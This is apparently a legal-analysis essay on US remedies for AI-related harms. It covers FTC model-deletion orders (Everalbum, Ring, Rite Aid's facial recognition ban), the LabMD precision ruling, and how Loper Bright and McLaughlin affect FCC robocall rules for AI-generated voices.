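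The commissioners who promoted deletion wanted it in addition to money. In 2019 the FTC fined Google over children's data on YouTube and fined Facebook $5 billion, but it let both keep the technology they had built. Chopra dissented in both cases. In the YouTube case he objected that the fine would not undo the value that the children's data had added to Google's predictive algorithm. He called the Everalbum order "an important course correction". Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, compared the order to the refunds that the agency won when companies sold products deceptively. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) quotes her as wanting to "apply this principle to privacy cases". She described those refunds as routine, so she saw deletion as extending the agency's existing practice to privacy cases, which it had handled badly.

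Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty for Alleged Misuse*, written while the Supreme Court was still considering *AMG*, discussed that case alongside the fact that Everalbum paid nothing. The prospect of losing the power to obtain refunds may have made deletion more attractive to some officials. But the FTC did not require deletion consistently. In 2023 Amazon settled charges that it had used children's voice recordings to train Alexa, and the agency let it keep the existing models and restricted only future training.

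### The legal basis

The FTC has never had to defend model deletion in court, so the arguments for its legal basis come from commissioners' articles and from scholars. Slaughter relied on the agency's power to order relief "reasonably tailored" to a violation. Wilf-Townsend relies on Section 13(b), since he regards deletion as an injunction that takes no money from the company and is therefore still available after *AMG*.

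His argument matters for only half the orders in the table. Weight Watchers, Ring and Edmodo settled in federal court, where the power to issue an injunction comes from Section 13(b). The FTC issued the orders against Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum and Avast through its administrative process, under a statute that *AMG* did not interpret. For those orders, the FTC would have to show that deletion is related closely enough to the violation. That would have been difficult if Everalbum had fought the case, because it isn't clear that the company got its training images through either of the deceptions the FTC charged.

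A company fighting deletion in federal court could quote the remedy's own supporters. Chopra said that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", and Slaughter called the remedy algorithmic disgorgement. Both phrases describe taking away a past gain, and the Supreme Court said that an injunction under Section 13(b) does not do that. A company that had stopped misusing data years earlier could also argue that Section 13(b) no longer applied, and the FTC would need to answer that using the model continues the violation.

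The agency's answer would be strongest when a model is still doing harm, for example by revealing private information, because a judge could order deletion to prevent future injury without discussing profits. The answer would be weaker for a model like Paravision's, which recognized faces for business customers but did not give them the photos Everalbum had used to train it. The main reason to destroy such a model is to deter other companies, and fines usually have the same purpose.

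Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, stress a more practical source of the FTC's power, its ability to obtain settlement terms that a court might not order. They expected the FTC to keep seeking deletion until a court told it to stop. A company has an incentive to settle rather than test the question in court, because a lawsuit is expensive and brings bad publicity, and a small firm's model may be worth less than the cost of defending the case.

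### The "no bad bytes" rule

Wilf-Townsend accepts that the FTC can order deletion but thinks the agency has defined the remedy far too broadly. He calls its approach a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a company must destroy the whole model if any part of the training data was unlawful. The rule applies regardless of how much that data contributed, whether the company knew about the problem, or what the model is worth.

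Ordinary disgorgement is limited to the profit a wrongdoer made from the wrong, and the party seeking it must offer at least a reasonable estimate of that amount. The model-deletion rule has neither limit. One commentator illustrates the difference with Shakespeare's complete works, which amount to about 1.2 million tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion. If using the plays had been unlawful, the rule would have required OpenAI to delete GPT-4 over 0.000009 percent of its training data.

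He does not think the FTC has abused the rule so far. Cambridge Analytica built specialized tools on data it had gone to great lengths to obtain, and he believes most of the value of Everalbum's models came from its users' photos. He worries more about private lawsuits, in which a plaintiff with a small claim could threaten a company's main product and demand a settlement that bears no relation to the harm.

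He proposes replacing the rule with a test based on the factors judges already weigh before issuing an injunction. The judge first roughly estimates the model's value and how much of it comes from the unlawful data. If the data accounts for most of the value, deletion is probably appropriate. Otherwise, the judge considers whether the company knowingly broke the law, how much harm the model will do if it is kept, and how much deletion would hurt the company and outsiders who depend on the model. The judge also has to consider whether a lesser measure would work, such as filtering the model's output, training it further to avoid certain answers, or charging a fee each time it reproduces protected material.

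Wilf-Townsend borrows from property law for the harder cases. When someone mistakenly builds a few inches over a neighbor's boundary, courts often let the building stand and make the owner pay for the strip of land. They are much less forgiving of a builder who knew where the boundary was. Wilf-Townsend would resolve close cases in favor of the victim because the defendant has broken the law.

### Two invented models

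Suppose a gym chain photographs two million members and promises to use the pictures only for membership cards. It then spends $2 million training a face recognition model on them from scratch. The "no bad bytes" rule requires deletion, and so does Wilf-Townsend's test, because the model's entire value comes from using the photos in breach of that promise. Unlearning would not help the chain, since removing the influence of every photo would leave an untrained model. The chain could ask members for permission and train a new model on the photos of those who agree.

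Suppose a software company spends $100 million training a language model on 10 trillion tokens. One billion of them, about 750 million words, come from private customer-service chats that a supplier had no right to sell. The chats are 0.01 percent of the training data, so if every token contributed equally to the model, they would account for $10,000 of its cost. Under the FTC's rule, the company would still have to delete the entire $100 million model.

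Under the test, the result depends on the other facts. If the supplier had assured the company that the chats were lawful, and the model does not repeat them, a judge would probably leave the model alone and order the company to delete the chats and pay damages where the law allows. The judge might decide differently if the company had known that the chats were private and users could get the model to reveal customers' names and addresses. The judge would then ask whether a filter could reliably keep the model from revealing those details. Filters usually stop the common ways of extracting information but not every determined attempt, so deleting the model might be the only adequate protection, even though the chats made up so little of the data.

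The $10,000 figure is also uncertain. A billion tokens of real conversations might be the main reason the model is good at customer service, and would then be worth far more than their share of the text. The parties could train two small models, one with the chats and one without, and compare them, but each side's experts would probably dispute the result. Kaminski raises this objection in her Jotwell review. Part of the appeal of deletion is that nobody has to put a price on a privacy violation, but the test requires one. Wilf-Townsend replies that a rough estimate is usually enough. It would be enough for the gym chain, and for the language model if the chats were ordinary text. It would be less adequate for cases in between, such as a general model that a company bought and then refined with unlawful data.

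The example also shows why he treats the FTC differently from a private plaintiff. If one customer won a deletion order against the software company, the company could pay that customer not to enforce it. That would save a useful model, although the customer could demand an enormous sum. A public agency cannot comfortably sell a company permission to keep benefiting from a violation, so an excessive deletion order from the FTC would probably be carried out, and everyone would lose the model's value.

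Deletion can also hurt businesses that may have done nothing wrong. Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, argues that it often burdens those that built products on someone else's model while having little effect on the offender. Straub (2023), in *Algorithmic Disgorgement is Bad for Science and Society*, would instead make the offender release its algorithm to the public, with personal data removed, so that the company loses its advantage over competitors but society keeps the technology. That could work for a method of predicting demand, but it is a poor fit for the gym chain, because publishing a face recognition model would spread a tool that members never agreed to help build. Models that memorize their data could also reveal it to anyone who downloaded them.

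### Checking that a model is gone

A model's weights are a computer file that employees can copy in minutes. Copies may exist in backups, on engineers' computers or with customers, so an outsider cannot confirm that every copy has been deleted by inspecting the place where the model was stored.

The FTC therefore relied mainly on Everalbum's sworn statement. This was an odd safeguard because the company had already falsely promised customers that it would delete their data, but lying under oath carries criminal penalties, which lying to customers usually does not. The order also let FTC staff demand further sworn reports and records within ten days, interview employees who agreed to talk, and pose as customers. Everalbum had to create compliance records for ten years and keep each one for five.

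These powers work best when someone already suspects a problem. An FTC employee posing as a customer could find out whether Paravision still sold face recognition, but could not easily tell whether the product ran on an old model or a new one. Engineers or former employees could tell the agency, and a company that wanted to cheat would have to keep all of them quiet. An old model would be easier to hide if the company no longer sold it but still used it to help build its successors. One model can label data or generate examples for the next, and the definition in the Everalbum order does not settle whether a successor trained only on such examples was "developed in part" with the original photos.

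Copies outside the company are even harder to reach. Straub doubts that the FTC could make an uninvolved business destroy a product that had benefited from the unlawful data, or enforce deletion abroad. The Everalbum order covered the company, its employees and anyone acting together with it who knew of the order, which would not obviously include a customer that had only bought the software. The remedy hardly works for models whose developers have published the weights, because an order to Meta to delete a Llama model would not bind the people who have already downloaded it.

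The Ring order has a different gap. Ring had to delete its models "unless such deletion is technically infeasible", and Ring's own engineers were best placed to know whether it was. Deleting a file is not technically difficult, so the exception presumably covers models so entangled with other systems that the company could not remove them separately. An outsider would also find a claim of infeasibility hardest to check in those cases.

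### What courts have decided

Federal judges signed the Weight Watchers, Ring and Edmodo orders, but the companies had agreed to them, so nobody argued that the FTC lacked the power to require deletion. No company challenged an administrative deletion order in court. Wilf-Townsend found in 2025 that no court had yet ruled on model deletion.

The first rulings on model deletion may come from copyright law, where the legal basis is clearer. The New York Times has asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI models that contain its articles. The Copyright Act permits such an order but does not require it. The newspaper would have to show that money could not repair the harm and that both the balance of hardship and the public interest favor deletion. Those conditions would add most of the proportionality that Wilf-Townsend finds missing from the FTC's orders. Texas has also sought deletion,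 in a suit accusing Meta of breaking the state's biometric privacy law.

Judges may reject requests less drastic than deletion. In March 2025, Judge Eumi Lee in California refused to order Anthropic to restrict its training data while music publishers' copyright suit went on, as TorrentFreak reported in *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*. Li, in *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*, attributes the result partly to the publishers' vague request and concludes that the obstacle to such orders is more legal than technical. An order to delete a named model would be clear, but a judge who found the narrower request too vague might find deletion too severe.

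German courts have gone further in finding that a model can contain the works it learned from. The Munich Regional Court decided that a song lyric memorized in a model's weights is a copy, and it granted the music rights organization GEMA an injunction against OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. On July 31, 2026, the same court prohibited Suno, an American company that makes a music generator, from reproducing six compositions in Germany "through memorisation in the model", according to Conventus Law. Suno can still appeal, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*. If the ruling stands and Suno cannot remove the memorized songs from its model, it will have to license them, retrain the model or withdraw it from Germany.

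## Rite Aid: banning a harmful use of AI

Everalbum had to delete its models because of how it got its training photos, but the FTC's December 2023 case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, was about the harm caused by using an AI system. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition to identify suspected shoplifters, and the system often flagged the wrong people. To settle, the company paid no money but agreed not to use facial recognition in its stores for five years and to delete its customers' images and any models derived from them.

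The Rite Aid order imposed a severe remedy with no payment less than three years after *AMG*, as the substitution claim would predict. But Rite Aid was bankrupt and already bound by a 2010 FTC order, and both facts affected what the agency could have collected.

### What the FTC alleged

According to the FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023), Rite Aid ran the system in hundreds of stores without telling customers. The FTC's (2023) complaint in federal court explains how it worked. Rite Aid and two vendors compiled a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people, most of whom the company suspected of crimes in its stores. Many of the pictures were poor stills from security cameras or phones. Cameras photographed everyone who came in, and software compared each face with the watchlist. When two faces were similar enough, employees received an alert on their phones.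 For most people on the list, employees were instructed to ask the person to leave and to call the police if they refused. The software gave each match a confidence score, but the alerts generally left it out.

Rite Aid trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and a longer watchlist produces more false matches. If a system wrongly matches two different faces once in every ten million comparisons, a watchlist of 20,000 people gives each innocent shopper a 1 in 500 chance of setting off an alert. A store with 1,000 shoppers a day would then get about two false alerts daily. If it compared shoppers with only 200 local suspects, it would get about one false alert every 50 days.

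Between December 2019 and July 2020, Rite Aid's system produced more than 5,000 alerts in stores over 100 miles from the one that had added the suspect to the watchlist. In May 2020, employees in the Bronx added a picture that set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99 percent of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded outcomes for fewer than 3 percent of those alerts, and every recorded outcome was a bad match. Nobody can calculate the system's overall error rate, because employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of all alerts.

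Employees acting on false matches followed customers, searched them, ordered them out and accused them of theft in front of others. They searched an 11-year-old girl. They called the police about a Black woman after the software matched her to a picture of someone employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

The FTC alleged that Black, Asian, Latino and female customers faced the greatest risk. White people were the largest group in the areas surrounding about 80 percent of Rite Aid's stores, but about 60 percent of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas, so a store in one of those other areas was about six times as likely to have the system. Alerts were also more likely to have low confidence scores in Black and Asian areas, and when the person on the watchlist had a typically feminine name. Because the agency based these comparisons on neighborhoods and names,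 they are better evidence of who faced more risk than of how many people in each group Rite Aid misidentified.

Rite Aid disputed the allegations. Zboraj reported in *Rite Aid Banned From Using Facial Recognition as Part of FTC Settlement* that the company described the program as a limited pilot it had ended more than three years earlier.

### Why the FTC charged unfairness

The FTC charged Rite Aid with unfairness. It could not easily call the company's conduct deceptive, as it had Everalbum's, because Rite Aid had not broken a promise about facial recognition. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* identifies the case as the agency's first use of its unfairness power against an allegedly discriminatory use of AI.

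An unfairness charge requires substantial injury, and the FTC pointed to humiliation, the risk of wrongful arrest, and customers who could not buy medicine because employees sent them away. Customers could hardly avoid a system they did not know about, and Rite Aid had told employees not to reveal it. The FTC charged that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm from false matches. The racial disparity was one of the risks Rite Aid had ignored, so the FTC could have won without proving discrimination. The same theory would cover a carelessly used system whose mistakes harmed all groups equally.

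The FTC sued under Section 13(b), which covers only current or imminent violations, but Rite Aid had stopped using facial recognition in 2020. The agency argued that Rite Aid had stopped only when it learned that the press was about to report on the program, and that the company still ran stores and could start again. It also argued that Rite Aid was still violating the 2010 order. Rite Aid settled, so no judge ruled on whether these arguments satisfied Section 13(b).

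### The ban and the conditions for later use

Judge Kelley Hodge approved the settlement in February 2024. In her short order, *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (FTC, 2024), Rite Aid agrees to let the FTC replace the 2010 order with a much longer one that contains the ban and the deletion requirement. A breach of the new FTC order could therefore bring the civil penalties that apply to such orders.

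For five years, Rite Aid may not use facial recognition for security or surveillance in any store, pharmacy or online shop, or help anyone else do so there. The ban does not cover ordinary security cameras, face logins for employees who agree to them, or medical uses that patients agree to.

Rite Aid had 45 days to delete the photos and videos it had used with the system, along with any models "derived in whole or in part" from them, and to swear to the FTC that it had done so. It had 60 days to identify outsiders who had received the images or models, send them the complaint and the order, tell them to delete the material and demand written confirmation. Rite Aid had to forward their replies to the FTC, but the order has no provision for recipients who refuse. The order also exempts government bodies, so a police department could keep any images it had received.

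After the ban ends, Rite Aid may use facial recognition again only if it meets a long list of conditions. The same conditions apply immediately to other biometric surveillance, such as software that recognizes people by voice or gait. Many of the conditions address failures that the FTC alleged.

| What the FTC alleged | What Rite Aid must do before or during any later use |
|---|---|
| It never tested the system's accuracy | Test before use and every 12 months, in conditions like those in its stores, and measure whether error rates differ by race, sex, age or disability |
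| It used poor pictures and kept them after repeated false matches | Set written quality standards, review the watchlist monthly and remove any picture linked to two or more errors |
| It barely trained employees | Train them every year to judge a match and to recognize their own biases |
| It did not track false matches | Record any finding that an alert was wrong, and what employees did in response |
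| It hid the system from customers | Post notices, tell people when it lists them or acts against them unless safety prevents it, and answer complaints |
| It kept pictures indefinitely | Delete them within five years in most cases |

Under these rules, Rite Aid would have removed the Bronx picture at the first monthly review after its second known error. Rite Aid must also stop using a system if it lacks scientific evidence that the results are likely to be accurate, or if it has reason to believe that errors could cause substantial harm and changes to its program do not promptly remove the risk.

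### Deletion as a product recall

*FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies*, by the privacy group EPIC, gives the usual reason for the deletion, that it stops a business from profiting from illegally obtained data. That reasoning fits Everalbum better than Rite Aid, because the FTC did not charge that photographing Rite Aid's shoppers was illegal in itself.

Law professor Christina Lee offers a better explanation in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, which Lee lists as forthcoming in the UC Irvine Law Review. According to Kaminski's Jotwell review, Lee thinks the FTC has been using two remedies that work the same way but have different purposes. One takes away what a company gained by misusing data to build a model. The other addresses the harm a model does and resembles a product recall, which requires a pattern of dangerous defects but no proof that the seller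 did anything wrong. Frazier and Lee (2026), on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, treat Rite Aid as the case in which the FTC extended deletion from unlawful data collection to unfair use.

The distinction affects whether a court would uphold deletion, because after *AMG* the FTC would do better to justify deletion as a way to prevent future injury. In Rite Aid's case, the FTC would still have had to show that a system the company had switched off in 2020 threatened anyone.

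A regulator can also escalate a recall, starting with a warning label or a minor repair and moving on to stopping production and requiring refunds. If the FTC had followed that sequence with Rite Aid, it might first have required the company to show employees the confidence scores or limit each store to a local watchlist. Instead it began with a ban and left the repairs for later. That was defensible because Rite Aid had ignored false matches for years, but it would be harsher on a company that had tested its system and missed a flaw.

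According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), European regulators can order recalls under the EU AI Act, but Congress has passed no general law for stopping AI systems. The FTC therefore has to prove an unfair or deceptive practice before it can stop a system, which a recall would not require. Perez had two language models classify reports of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of 1,213 incidents. Where the harm was informational, economic or societal, the missing means of stopping the system were mostly legal or institutional rather than technical.

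Lee's objections to deletion, that it often spares the offender and burdens firms that rely on a shared model, also apply to a recall. A recall of a defective car is aimed at the manufacturer, but different firms may build, adapt and use the same AI model. Rite Aid was only a user, and had bought its software from two vendors, one of which disclaimed in its contract any responsibility for misidentification. The order covered only models derived from Rite Aid's images, so a vendor that had trained its face-matching software on other pictures could go on selling it to other stores.

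Suppose instead that one of the vendors had used Rite Aid's images to improve a model that 50 other retailers relied on. If the vendor obeyed the instruction to delete, all 50 would lose the model, including those that checked every match before acting. Lee accepts that this may be justified when the conduct is egregious or the potential harm is great, but thinks many cases will not meet that standard. The ban on use avoided both problems because it applied only to Rite Aid, which had chosen not to test the system and had told employees to act on its alerts.

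### LabMD and the need for precise orders

A ban is also easier to enforce than a duty to be careful, as the FTC learned in its case against LabMD, a laboratory that tested patients for cancer. The agency alleged that LabMD protected patient data so badly that its conduct was unfair. An in-house judge dismissed the case, but the commissioners reversed the decision, according to *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Cybersecurity Order Against LabMD* (2018) by Ropes & Gray, the firm that represented LabMD on appeal. The commissioners ordered LabMD to set up a reasonable data security program, put an employee in charge of it, assess risks, adopt reasonable safeguards, oversee vendors and adjust the program as it learned more.

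On June 6, 2018, three judges of a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, unanimously threw out the order. They assumed that LabMD's conduct had been unfair, but held that an order must state what it prohibits "with clarity and precision", as Hunton's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Data Security Order* reports. The FTC's order did not prohibit any particular practice. The Washington Legal Foundation (2018), a group that opposes broad regulation, explains that the FTC needs clear and convincing evidence of a violation to punish a company for breaking an order, and that the court thought the FTC could never prove to that standard that a practice was unreasonable.

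Suppose the FTC accuses a company under such an order of failing to require a second login step, such as a security key. The agency's expert testifies that a reasonable program needs one, and the company's expert testifies that it does not. Nothing in the order helps the judge settle the disagreement. If the order required a second login step for every employee, the judge would only need to determine whether the company had introduced one.

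This gives the FTC a reason to prefer bans and deletions, because a judge can tell whether a pharmacy is running facial recognition without deciding how careful a pharmacy should be. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 past remedies, likewise recommends bans on specific features and deletion. The agency can also spell out the duties of care it imposes, as it did with Rite Aid. The 2010 order required a "reasonably designed" security program, much like the LabMD order. The order that replaced it requires a second login step that does not use text messages, security testing every four months, and contracts that oblige vendors to report breaches within 72 hours. Such details are enforceable but can become outdated, and a list of technical requirements for an AI system would probably do so sooner than a ban.

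The *LabMD* ruling binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and the Rite Aid case was in Pennsylvania. Alston & Bird's *LabMD* (2018) cautioned against concluding that the FTC could no longer regulate data security, while Crowell & Moring's *Eleventh Circuit Reins in the Federal Trade Commission* (2018) said the decision might affect all of the agency's consumer protection orders. Some of the Rite Aid conditions would still be open to challenge. Experts could argue for a long time over whether a change to the program had "substantially" eliminated a risk.

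The ban had a different weakness because it forbids even careful use of facial recognition, while the FTC accused Rite Aid of using the technology without reasonable safeguards. If Rite Aid had fought the case, the FTC would have had to defend the ban as fencing-in relief, and the agency's best argument would have been the company's record under the 2010 order.

*LabMD* offers another explanation than the substitution claim. The decision gave the FTC a reason to choose concrete remedies three years before *AMG* and more than a year before the first deletion order. But the agency kept using duties of care, and it imposed a longer set of them on Rite Aid along with the ban.

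### Why Rite Aid paid nothing

Rite Aid filed for bankruptcy on October 15, 2023, two months before the FTC sued. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, but an exception for government regulatory cases let the FTC obtain the ban. The exception does not cover collecting a money judgment. The settlement's terms also create no contingent liability and do not prevent Rite Aid from distributing its assets in bankruptcy. Any payment would have left less for the company's other creditors. Bankruptcy doesn't fully explain the lack of a payment, however, because the FTC could have imposed a penalty and suspended it, as it had done with Edmodo six months earlier.

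Because the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had been violating the 2010 order since at least 2017, the agency had a possible route to civil penalties, which *AMG* had not affected. The alleged violations concerned how Rite Aid vetted more than 420 outside firms that received personal information, and had little to do with facial recognition. Rite Aid had often questioned vendors by phone without recording their answers, and its contracts often lacked security requirements.

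A penalty case would also have run into the vagueness problem in *LabMD*, since the 2010 order required only "reasonable steps" in choosing vendors. The FTC partly avoided this by showing that Rite Aid had ignored its own written policies, which were more specific than the order. But in its complaint the FTC asked only for an injunction and whatever other relief the judge thought proper. Its own lawyers filed the suit, whereas the Justice Department usually brings suits for penalties.

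Refunds would have suited this case poorly even before *AMG*, because customers had not paid for facial recognition, and people whom employees wrongly ordered out of a store had usually bought nothing. Section 19 allows damages for other losses, but only for dishonest or fraudulent conduct, and the FTC mostly accused Rite Aid of carelessness.

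## Loper Bright: agencies lose deference on what their statutes mean

*AMG* and *LabMD* limited what the FTC could order a company to do. *Loper Bright*, decided in June 2024, ended judges' deference to agencies on what their statutes mean. It affects nearly every federal agency and concerns the earlier question of whether a statute covers a company's conduct at all. If losing deference made rules harder to defend, agencies may have turned to settlements instead, which would be another version of the substitution claim.

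### From *Chevron* to *Loper Bright*

Courts used to defer to agencies under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court case about air pollution. The Clean Air Act regulated any "stationary source" of pollution, and the Environmental Protection Agency let states count a whole factory as one source, so a company could add a polluting machine if it cut emissions elsewhere in the plant. The Court upheld the policy using a two-step test. A judge first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question and, if it had, applied Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even one the judge would not have chosen. Congress had not specified whether a source was a machine or a factory, so the agency won.

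The agency could also adopt a different permissible reading, for example under a new administration. After a 2005 ruling, it could even override a court's earlier interpretation of an ambiguous statute.

The U.S. Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about fishing regulations. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how courts review agencies, which tells judges to decide "all relevant questions of law". He reasoned that every statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacts it, and that any other reading "is not permissible". Judges have to find that meaning whether or not an agency is involved, he concluded.

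Agencies still have some influence over how judges read their statutes. A judge may give weight to an agency's view, without being bound by it, if its reasoning is thorough and sound, and especially if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and has held to it since. Judges also still defer to agencies on policy choices and findings of fact. Congress can also give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "reasonable". The judge then decides only how far the discretion extends and whether the agency used it rationally.

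The government had defended *Chevron* partly by arguing that deference keeps federal law uniform. Roberts doubted that it did, and saw no reason to think Congress would prefer uniform readings to correct ones. Robocall law has since become a test of what happens without deference.

### Is a cloned voice "artificial"?

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally prohibits calls to homes and mobile phones that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has consented. Congress did not define "artificial". In February 2024, less than three weeks after AI-generated calls imitated President Biden in New Hampshire, the FCC announced that the word covers AI-generated voices. In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial "because a person is not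 speaking" the words. Callers therefore must identify themselves and obtain consent, which must be in writing if they are selling something. The FCC refused to exempt AI systems that act as the equivalent of a live agent.

Under *Chevron*, a company contesting this reading would have had little chance of winning, because the statute doesn't define "artificial" and the FCC's definition is at least permissible. Under *Loper Bright*, the FCC has to show that its definition is the best one, and it probably can. An imitation of a human voice is artificial in the ordinary sense. A federal appeals court had already described an artificial voice in similar terms in 2023, and no commenter in the FCC's inquiry opposed the conclusion. The FCC ruled 33 years after the statute was enacted, which weakens the ruling's claim to special respect, but the ruling matches one from 2020 on call centers where live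 agents select recorded clips to play.

The FCC's ruling is more open to challenge in less obvious cases. For example, a call-center worker might speak live while software changes his accent. The FCC's stated reason does not apply because a person is speaking, but the ruling also covers technologies that "resemble human voices". *Chevron* would have let the FCC decide either way, but now each judge who hears such a case will have to decide.

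### McLaughlin frees the trial courts

The FCC had a second protection that most agencies lacked. The Hobbs Act requires anyone who wants a court to strike down an FCC order to go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Many trial judges concluded that, after that deadline, they had to apply the FCC's reading of the statute in every later lawsuit, even if they thought it was wrong.

The Supreme Court rejected that view in a case about junk faxes. McLaughlin Chiropractic had sued McKesson, a healthcare company, over unsolicited faxes. While the case was pending, the FCC ruled that the statute did not cover faxes received through an online service. The lower courts treated the ruling as binding, which severely weakened the class action. On June 20, 2025, the Court reversed 6–3. According to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*, trial judges must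 determine the law's meaning themselves while giving the agency's view appropriate respect. Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that the Court found this consistent with the Hobbs Act because a trial judge who disagrees with the FCC does not declare its order invalid, but only decides whether the defendant in that case is liable under the correct reading of the statute.

The 60-day deadline for challenging the FCC's AI-voice ruling passed in April 2024, before *Loper Bright*. Since *McLaughlin*, though, a company sued over AI calls can still dispute the ruling, and Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos?* (2025) lists it among the FCC orders open to attack. TCPAWorld's *AI Calls After McLaughlin* (2025) cautions companies that AI callers still need consent. The change doesn't always help defendants, because in *McLaughlin* itself the FCC's reading had protected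 the company, and the plaintiff benefited when the Court freed the judge to reject it.

The AI-voice ruling may be less vulnerable than the FCC's older readings, on which it partly depends. In March 2025, three months before *McLaughlin*, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire refused to dismiss a lawsuit by the League of Women Voters and three voters over the New Hampshire calls (*League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer*, 2025). Two companies that had helped place the calls had asked for the dismissal. They did not dispute that a cloned voice was artificial, but argued that they had not "initiated" the calls, another term that Congress left undefined. The judge turned to FCC rulings from 2013 and 2015, under which a company can be liable if it was deeply involved in placing a call or knowingly let clients use its platform for illegal ones. Another judge could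 now define "initiate" more narrowly, which would give a company that supplies AI calling software to scammers a better chance of escaping liability.

### Different answers in different courts

Courts have already rejected some of the FCC's readings of the law. In January 2025 the Eleventh Circuit struck down an FCC rule aimed at companies that sell lists of potential customers. The rule would have required people to consent to robocalls from one seller at a time, and the court held that this went beyond the ordinary meaning of "prior express consent".

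A year later the Fifth Circuit rejected the FCC's 2012 requirement that consent to sales calls be in writing. Radley Bradford had given a pest-control company his mobile number and later sued over its recorded calls about renewing his service. In *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control of TX* (2026), Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod based her decision on a 1990 law dictionary, which defined express consent as consent given either aloud or in writing. She did not discuss whether a rule the FCC had maintained for 14 years deserved any respect, and she did not treat Congress's instruction to write regulations implementing the statute as permission to define consent.

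Suppose a company uses an AI voice to make 10,000 sales calls to the mobile phones of people who agreed over the phone but not in writing. The statute lets people sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was willful, so under the FCC's rule the company could owe between $5 million and $15 million. In Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, where *Bradford* binds federal trial judges, it would owe nothing. It remains at risk elsewhere because, as JD Supra's *Fifth Circuit Limits TCPA Prior Express Written Consent Requirements* notes, the Fifth Circuit did not strike down the rule.

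Courts have split similarly over text messages, which matters for companies that use chatbots to sell by text. The FCC has long treated texts as calls. Hogan Lovells' *District Courts Increasingly Divided on Whether the TCPA Allows Do-Not-Call Claims* describes a February 2026 decision in Georgia that people on the national do-not-call list cannot sue over marketing texts. A federal judge in Illinois has since ruled the opposite way, according to Orrick's *Court allows putative class action to proceed* (2026).

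In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided that a text with a video attached was not a call "using" a prerecorded voice, because the recipient had to press play. The court read the statute as regulating how a call begins, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Texts Are Calls Under the TCPA* (2026). A company could try to extend that reasoning to AI by having a person greet the customer and offer to switch to an AI voice. The FCC's 2020 ruling on recorded clips would count against that argument, but only to the extent that a judge found the ruling persuasive.

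The Washington Legal Foundation (2025) predicted this divergence soon after *McLaughlin*. Plaintiffs can look for courts that read the statute broadly, and national companies have to follow the strictest reading or run different campaigns in different states. The uncertainty should shrink as appeals courts rule. Their readings will last longer than the FCC's did because a later commission can no longer override them. If the appeals courts agree that a cloned voice is artificial, an FCC friendlier to AI companies could not simply redefine the word.

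The FCC could still exempt some calls from the robocall law, because the statute expressly gives it that power. Under *Loper Bright*, its exemptions are therefore easier to defend in court than new restrictions. A proposal in the Federal Register (2024) included both: it would have let people with disabilities use AI voices on calls without fear of lawsuits, and required other callers to disclose that they were using AI.

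### From rules to settlements

Without deference, agencies that expect to lose in court over their rules could stop writing them altogether and settle with companies one at a time instead. A rule applies to a whole industry, so a trade association has good reason to challenge it before it takes effect, and judges who no longer have to defer should strike down more rules. A settlement binds a single company that has usually given up its right to appeal, so a judge rarely has to decide whether the agency read the statute correctly.

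Industry does challenge important rules. In October 2024 the FTC finalized a rule requiring companies to make subscriptions as easy to cancel as to start. It would have covered most AI chatbots sold by monthly fee. Trade groups sued almost immediately, and the Eighth Circuit threw out the entire rule on July 8, 2025, days before companies had to comply.

But the FTC lost because it skipped a required analysis, not because of *Loper Bright*. When the agency proposes changing a rule in a way that will affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, it must publish a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives. The FTC skipped this step because it estimated that its proposal would fall below the threshold. It had also estimated that about 106,000 businesses offered such subscriptions, so an average cost of only about $943 each would have reached $100 million. After an administrative law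 judge found that the cost would exceed the threshold, the FTC published an analysis only with the final rule, too late for public comment. The court did not decide whether the FTC Act allowed the rule. *Chevron* never excused an agency from following the procedures Congress had set, so the FTC would probably have lost before *Loper Bright* too.

The SEC's attempt to regulate AI failed before any court could review it. In July 2023 the agency proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralize conflicts of interest in software that predicts or steers investors' behavior. For example, the rule would have barred an app from nudging customers toward trades because they earned the firm more money. The industry objected that the definition of such software was broad enough to cover ordinary spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others,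 after President Trump had appointed a new chair.

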